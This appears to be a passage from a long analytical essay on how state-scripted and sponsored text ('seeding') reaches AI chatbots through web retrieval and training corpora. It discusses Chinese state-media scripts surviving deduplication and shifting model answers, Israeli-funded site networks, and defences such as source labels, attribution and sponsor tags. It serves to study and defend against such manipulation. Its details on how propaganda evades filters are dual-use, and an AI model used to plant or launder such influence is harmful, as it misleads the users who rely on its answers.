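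The 57% depends heavily on FDD's choices. Its experts drew up the list of state-aligned outlets, which includes Qatar's Al Jazeera and the South China Morning Post but no Israeli outlet. The list also includes the Kremlin's website, although one question was about Russia's stated justifications for invading Ukraine, for which the Kremlin is a proper source. About two thirds of the questions were framed from one side's perspective. The report recommends that AI companies give state-controlled media lower priority, which suits FDD's wider policy aims, so the report's explanation should be tested separately.

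Siskind didn't compare how often chatbots cited open and blocked outlets, and a side experiment gives some reason to doubt that openness explains the citations. When her team sent questions through the developer interface instead of the ordinary chat window, Al Jazeera appeared in 45% of the answers on Gaza, down from 70%, and Pravda appeared about a fifth as often. Al Jazeera's site was equally open in both cases, so openness can't explain the difference. The report also measures what chatbots look up, not what they learned in training. Openness may well help propaganda get into a training corpus, but the robots.txt study is better evidence for that.

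### Whether a defence should favour the truth

Parity would make the contractor and the residents pay the same, without giving an advantage to whichever of them is right. A distinction in the blogger Scott Alexander's 2017 essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* explains why this might not satisfy anyone. Alexander called violence and rhetoric symmetric weapons because they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, and reasoned argument asymmetric because it works better for people who are right. He argued that people who win with symmetric weapons win for reasons unrelated to being right. He was writing about political debate, but a filter that only equalises prices is symmetric in the same sense.

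An asymmetric defence would make false claims more expensive to spread than true ones, but the difference would have to be large to offset a wide gap in budgets. In the earlier example, the dam company could afford 2,500 articles and the residents 80. If the company's claims were false, they would have to cost more than 31 times as much as true ones for the residents to match its output. A smaller difference would still help when the two sides had similar budgets.

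One objection to filtering out false claims is that the developer would decide what is true for everyone who used its model. A developer filtering claims about glyphosate in 2016 would have had to side with either the World Health Organization's cancer agency or the Environmental Protection Agency. To filter claims about the Arle, it would have to predict floods. Developers would also be judging claims about their own products. A mistaken filter could also remove a true minority view from a whole corpus, leaving little in it to correct the mistake.

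Some rules don't require a verdict on each claim. Many medical journals, including the BMJ and PLoS Medicine, refuse research that the tobacco industry has paid for, without having to find an error in any particular paper. *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* explains that the journals base this on the industry's record, and admit that it involves social justice as well as science. A developer could copy the rule only where it knew who had paid. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* tested a program on papers about benzene, cobalt and aspartame. When the program reported that a study disclosed industry funding, it was right 98 to 100% of the time. However, it can find only what authors disclose. It might have detected that the 2000 glyphosate review thanked Monsanto staff for "scientific support", but not that they had written it.

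Other rules favour truth because true claims are easier to defend when someone checks them. A rule might favour pages that name their witnesses and link to their data, which is easy for an honest author and gives critics a way to expose a liar. Such a rule would have caught much of the Storm-1516 material, which had few quotations. It would have been less useful against the tobacco companies or Monsanto, whose secrets came out largely because lawsuits forced them to hand over documents. A developer can't force anyone to do that. It can remove or mark papers that journals have retracted, which leaves the judgement to the journals, but in the glyphosate case the retraction took 25 years.

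### The prices that would settle the matter

Supporters of parity and supporters of asymmetry disagree partly about facts. If honest persuasion already favours truth, a defender has less need to favour it deliberately. The relevant prices can be measured, though nobody seems to have compiled them in one place. Each would have to be measured for both true claims and comparable false ones.

| Earned signal | Price to measure | Likely records |
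|---|---|---|
| Original writing | Hours to draft and check an article with AI | Newsrooms, agencies |
| Editorial placement | Pitches and fees per accepted article | Agency invoices |
| Real readership | Cost per person who reads to the end | Publishers' traffic and advertising accounts |
| Wikipedia | Hours per edit that survives a year | Public edit histories, editors' time logs |
| Citations | Sponsor's spending per independent citation | Grants, litigation documents |

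Editorial placement would suit an experiment. Editors could agree to receive some test pitches over the following year, without knowing which ones, and the testers would withdraw any accepted article before publication. Half the pitches would make a claim that official measurements support, and half a similar claim that the same measurements contradict. Suppose each pitch costs $100, and editors accept 10% of the true ones and 4% of the false ones. A true placement then costs $1,000 and a false one $2,500. The testers would need about 280 pitches of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference in acceptance rates.

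A ratio close to 1 would mean that editors don't make false claims more expensive than true ones, and that parity gives readers little protection against them. If false claims cost several times as much for every signal in the table, parity would give true claims an advantage without requiring the developer to judge which claims are true. The testers would have to repeat the measurements every year or so, because better AI could make convincing false pitches cheaper.

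The experiment works only for claims with settled answers. Editors can check a river's recorded flow, but not whether a dam will be worth its cost in fifty years. A company has more reason to spend money on the second kind of claim.

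## Whether models discount persuasion as readers do

Nobody can check today whether the Arle dam will be worth its cost in fifty years, but a newspaper reader can see who is arguing for it and allow for that person's interest. The last question dividing the three views is whether AI models do anything similar. If they do, the dam company gains little from text that a model can trace back to it, however cheap the text was. If a model repeats the company's claim in a neutral voice, the person using the chatbot can't see that the claim comes from an interested party.

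A reader can use odds to work out how much to discount a report from an interested source. In the earlier example, an independent report moved a reader from even odds that the dam would prevent floods to 2:1. The company would very likely publish a favourable report either way, say with a 95% chance if the dam would prevent floods and a 90% chance if it wouldn't. Its report should therefore move the reader from even odds to only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06:1.

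People discount persuasion imperfectly, and over time they forget to do it. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss reported giving students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Immediately afterwards, the articles had changed many more opinions when attributed to trusted sources than to distrusted ones. Four weeks later the difference had gone. Herbert Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that reminding people of the source brought it back.

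A chatbot that has just looked up a page is like the student who has just read an article with the source's name on it. A model that learned the text in training is more like the student four weeks later, except that the developer's software may have removed the name before training began.

### How Chinese state scripts reach the models

The fullest evidence comes from China, where party and commercial newspapers publish articles scripted by the central government. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, July 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this text through AI training in six linked studies. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both "state-coordinated media".

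The team compared these articles with CulturaX, a public corpus made from Common Crawl. They counted a page as a match if its five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with those of a state-coordinated article. Two pages with 400 different sequences each would have to share at least 80 to match. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language pages (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, from 3.3% to 24% depending on the keyword.

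Only 12% of the matching pages were on known government or news domains. Roughly 2.7 million others were elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked official sites would miss most of the text. The matching pages also remained after CulturaX's creators removed duplicates. Two pages of 400 sequences each that share 80 have a Jaccard similarity of 80/720, or 0.11, far below the 0.75 at which the Olmo 3 team treated academic PDFs as near-copies. A page that mixes official passages with other text therefore stays, and the same official wording can appear in the corpus many times.

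Waight and colleagues also looked for this wording in commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. Messing, one of the team, later found that newer models complete the phrases at substantially higher rates.

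### What the text does to a model's answers

To test cause and effect, the team further trained versions of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. One version trained on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news matched to the scripted articles by topic and date, and a third on random Chinese pages from CulturaX. The team asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

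An unchanged model would win half of these comparisons. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model won almost 80%. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random pages answered yes, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

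The matched news articles cover the same subjects in the same language, which gives the experiment a control that the Wikipedia study lacked. They show that the scripts had an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese news coverage. But in both studies, the new text was highly concentrated and came last in training, when it probably has more influence. Waight and colleagues say they do not know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training.

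They therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial chatbots, reasoning that an answer draws more heavily on training text in the language of the question. They put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that the nine research assistants comparing them couldn't tell which was which. On questions about China, the raters picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

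With a language model as the judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, so the pattern was stronger in the larger models. It also held for questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party. Ordinary Chinese writing may explain some of the gap, since random Chinese pages also made Llama more favourable.

The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Four commercial models answered questions about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers in its national language tended to be compared with those in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were similar to the English ones or slightly less favourable. The pattern held when the team used Spanish or Chinese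 instead of English for the comparison.

This result is a correlation. Countries that control their media differ from others in many ways, including how much independent writing in their language is online. The judge was again a language model. Several authors have financial or professional ties to AI companies, and Messing accepted a job at Google DeepMind after the journal had accepted the paper. The finding does not make those companies look good, so the ties give little reason to doubt it.

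### Influence that nobody aimed at chatbots

Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". Margaret Roberts, a co-author, says in Clark and Kiderra's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the findings are not evidence that governments control their media "with chatbots in mind". The Chinese government wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, so a rule against text published mainly for machines, or any other test of intent to seed, would leave them all in the training corpus.

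A rule against concealment would work a little better. A commercial newspaper that prints a government script under its own name hides who wrote it, as the travel blogger hides the dam company's fee. But most of the matching pages were on neither government nor news sites, and someone who reposts an article may not know that officials wrote it.

Deletion has drawbacks too, because a filter that removed official wording repeated across many sites would remove vaccination advice along with propaganda. The team briefly examined public health messages, using 41 different vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, and concluded that institutions other than state media can influence models in the same way. In some languages, the filter would also remove a sizable share of the web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembled 118 million state media articles, found that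 state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

A developer with a collection of known scripts could keep the 3.1 million pages and use the matching method to label them as following the wording of a government text. The pages are useful for answering a question about what the Chinese government thinks about Taiwan, as long as the answer makes clear whose view they express. Labeling would not help with the contractor's articles about the Arle, because there is no published script to compare them with. It also would not restore what censors have removed, which Waight and colleagues consider as much a part of state influence as the scripts.

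### Sponsors' names in looked-up pages

In a July 2026 investigation of Clock Tower X, the firm that runs a network of websites for the Israeli government, Drop Site News tested whether chatbots tell users who sponsors a site. Its reporter asked several chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, one of the firm's sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini pointed out who was behind it, but Perplexity and Copilot did not.

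This was one question, and it was easier than most because it named the site. A user who asks about military aid has no reason to ask about Paxpoint, so the chatbot has to decide on its own whether to mention a source's sponsor. InsideOver's *Israele paga 46 milioni di dollari per "manipolare" i chatbot* reports that Gemini, like Copilot, cited the network's sites without saying that the Israeli government had paid for them. Both accounts of Gemini may be right, since describing a site and citing it in an answer are different tasks.

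*Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (Correio do Brasil, 2026) reports that Perplexity told Drop Site it provides citations and links so that people can read the original text and reach their own conclusions. That leaves users to discount persuasion themselves. It is still better than training data, because a link at least gives a suspicious user a source to check.

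Language models seem able to do more of this discounting themselves. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues found that in controlled experiments models discounted claims from biased sources much as people do. The models did so less reliably with realistic sponsored advertisements, partly because the ads contained distracting details. An instruction that drew attention to the speaker's motives and incentives restored much of this ability. A search chatbot could apply the same remedy by finding the sponsor's name in each page's footer and placing it beside the passage before the model writes its answer.

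Naming the source doesn't correct an unbalanced choice of sources, however. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) analysed 2,961 citations of national news outlets in 16 countries, which AI systems gave when answering questions in the local language. The systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. State outlets received 1.01 times the share of citations that their traffic would predict, and commercial outlets only 0.61 times, so the imbalance comes from citing commercial news too little rather than state news too much. One likely cause is that reputable publishers more often block AI crawlers, though these figures don't show whether it is the cause.

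### What happens to a label in training

Extraction software is likely to remove the footer that names Paxpoint's sponsor. A developer could keep the name by adding a source label, a line above the text identifying who wrote or paid for it. Researchers call training with such labels "metadata conditioning."

A label does not make a model discount anything by itself. Suppose that 80% of the passages about the Arle come from the dam company and 20% from other people, and that 95% of the company's passages and 40% of the others say the dam will stop floods. A model that predicts unlabelled text perfectly will learn the average:

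0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84.

With labels, the model can learn the two rates separately and will make the claim only 40% of the time when it continues a passage labelled as independent. But a chatbot user's question has no label, so the best prediction is again 84%. The developer must therefore also train the chatbot to answer as an independent source would.

Experiments show that this is possible for some kinds of text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues marked passages as good or bad during pretraining, then prompted the finished model to produce the good kind. This cut undesirable output, such as toxic language, by up to a factor of ten. But toxic language is much easier to recognise than one-sided writing about a dam.

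Source labels can also make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web address before its text, then left the addresses out near the end of training so that the model would work without them. One of their models reached the usual performance with a third less data. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes worked about as well, which suggests that the labels mainly helped the model group pages from the same source. Such a model would treat the Clock Tower X sites as separate sources unless the label also named their owner.

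Whether models learn less from text marked as unreliable seems to depend on what kind of text carried that mark earlier in training. In *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2024), Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on definitions of invented names, each beginning with one of two random tags. Definitions with one tag agreed with other facts in the training data, and those with the other tag did not. When the team then added new definitions, the model made more use of those with the tag that had marked the reliable ones.

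Plain warnings were much less effective in *Negation Neglect* (2026), by Mayne, McKinney and colleagues. They trained models on documents that made an invented claim, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran had won Olympic gold in the 100 metres, and repeatedly warned that it was false. The models then answered questions as if the claim were true almost as often as models trained without the warnings. When the same documents were in the prompt instead, the models recognised the claim as false. Models learned the denial much better in training when it was inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win".

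This suggests that disclosure footers may not lead models to discount sponsored text. A notice that a text comes from the State of Israel is separate from the claims above it and doesn't call them false, so a model could learn both without connecting them. Krasheninnikov's tags worked because the model had seen that one of them went with errors, but a careful sponsor's articles may contain no errors. They mislead by leaving things out, and a model learning to predict the next word gets little evidence of that.

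A more hopeful result concerns habits instead of facts. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on answers in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model wrote in capitals but in English, apparently because it had treated the Spanish as a result of the instruction. Similarly, a label saying that the dam company is praising its own project might stop a model from picking up the praise as its own attitude. The experiment doesn't show that this would work for a belief about floods.

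### A tag that removes credit but keeps the page

Google's "sponsored" tag for paid links is an example of machine-readable disclosure. Google introduced it in 2019 to supplement "nofollow", a tag that since 2005 had let site owners link to pages without vouching for them. Either tag generally stops Google from counting a link in favour of the page it points to, but both that page and the one linking to it can still appear in search results.

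A similar tag for training data would cover the whole page and name the sponsor. Extraction software would have to keep the tag so that the developer could avoid giving the page extra weight. Suppose a corpus contains 40 independent and 40 sponsored articles about the Arle, all with top scores. If the developer includes each independent article seven times, as the Olmo 3 team did with some of its best pages, and each sponsored article once, the corpus will contain 280 independent copies and 40 sponsored ones. This cuts the sponsored share from 50% to 12.5% without removing any articles.

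The comparison with links is imperfect because Google can cancel a link's credit without touching the page, whereas in training the text itself has the influence. A sponsored article that appears only once therefore still affects the model. If nobody else has written about the Arle, the sponsored share of the text about it stays at 100%, whatever weight the developer gives it.

Sponsors also need a reason to use the tag. Let w be the share of normal influence that a tagged article keeps, and p the chance that the developer discovers an untagged one and deletes it. An untagged article then has an expected influence of 1 − p, so an honest tag pays only if

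w ≥ 1 − p.

If developers catch one untagged sponsor in five, a tagged article has to keep at least 80% of its influence for tagging to be worthwhile to the sponsor. If tagging cuts influence to one seventh, developers would have to catch about 86%. Suppose a sponsor who is caught also loses other text worth L times as much as the article. Tagging is then worthwhile when w ≥ 1 − p − pL, where w is the share of influence a tagged article keeps and p is the chance of being caught without a tag. With p at 20% and L at 4, the sponsor is at least as well off tagging even if the tag removes all the influence. A developer who wants sponsors to disclose should therefore punish concealment across the sponsor's sites and treat tagged text generously. Clock Tower X already faces something like this, since American law requires its notices.

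### Answers that say who claims what

A developer can train the chatbot to attribute contested claims instead of relying on it to weigh them correctly. If a user asked about the Arle, the chatbot would say that the dam company expects fewer floods and that a group of residents disputes this. The user could then take the sources into account, as a newspaper reader does. Wikipedia's editors likewise attribute opinions to the people who hold them.

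Attribution works best for well-known positions, because many news reports connect the claim to the person making it. It works badly for laundered text, because a model that learned the scripts' view of Chinese democracy from hundreds of ordinary web pages has no basis for connecting it to the Publicity Department. A chatbot with a search tool might find the connection by looking up who else makes the claim, but it would first have to recognize that the claim was contested.

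Attribution can also help a seeder, because a government gains a good deal if every answer presents its account as one side of a debate, even with its name attached. Presenting an account this way is reasonable for a real dispute about a war, but not for an invented one. In the audit of Kremlin claims, chatbots sometimes presented Pravda's stories as one side of a dispute. A chatbot therefore needs some way to tell a contested claim from one that only its sponsor makes, and counting sources won't work if one sponsor can supply them all.

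### How far discounting would make convergence harmless

If labels and attribution worked, the convergence of seeding and ordinary persuasion would do little harm in open campaigns. An article from Paxpoint could be as well written as a newspaper essay, and the model would still treat it as the Israeli government's case. Developers wouldn't need to use its prose to tell it apart from ordinary advocacy, and the objection that filters remove lawful speech would be much weaker. This is nearly possible now for pages that a chatbot looks up.

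Hidden campaigns would keep their full influence, because the label on the travel blogger's article would name only the blogger and not the sponsor. A human reader would be equally deceived, so a model that relied on the article would do no worse than the people it was replacing. But if models got better at discounting disclosed persuasion, sponsors would have more reason to hide their involvement, since only the disclosed campaigns would lose influence.

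Models would also remain more exposed than readers in one way, because a model can train on all 300 of the contractor's local papers, while someone living near the Arle might come across two of them in a year. Even a model that allowed for each publisher's interest as well as a careful reader does would treat the papers as coming from 300 separate publishers, unless its developer had found out that they all belonged to the contractor.
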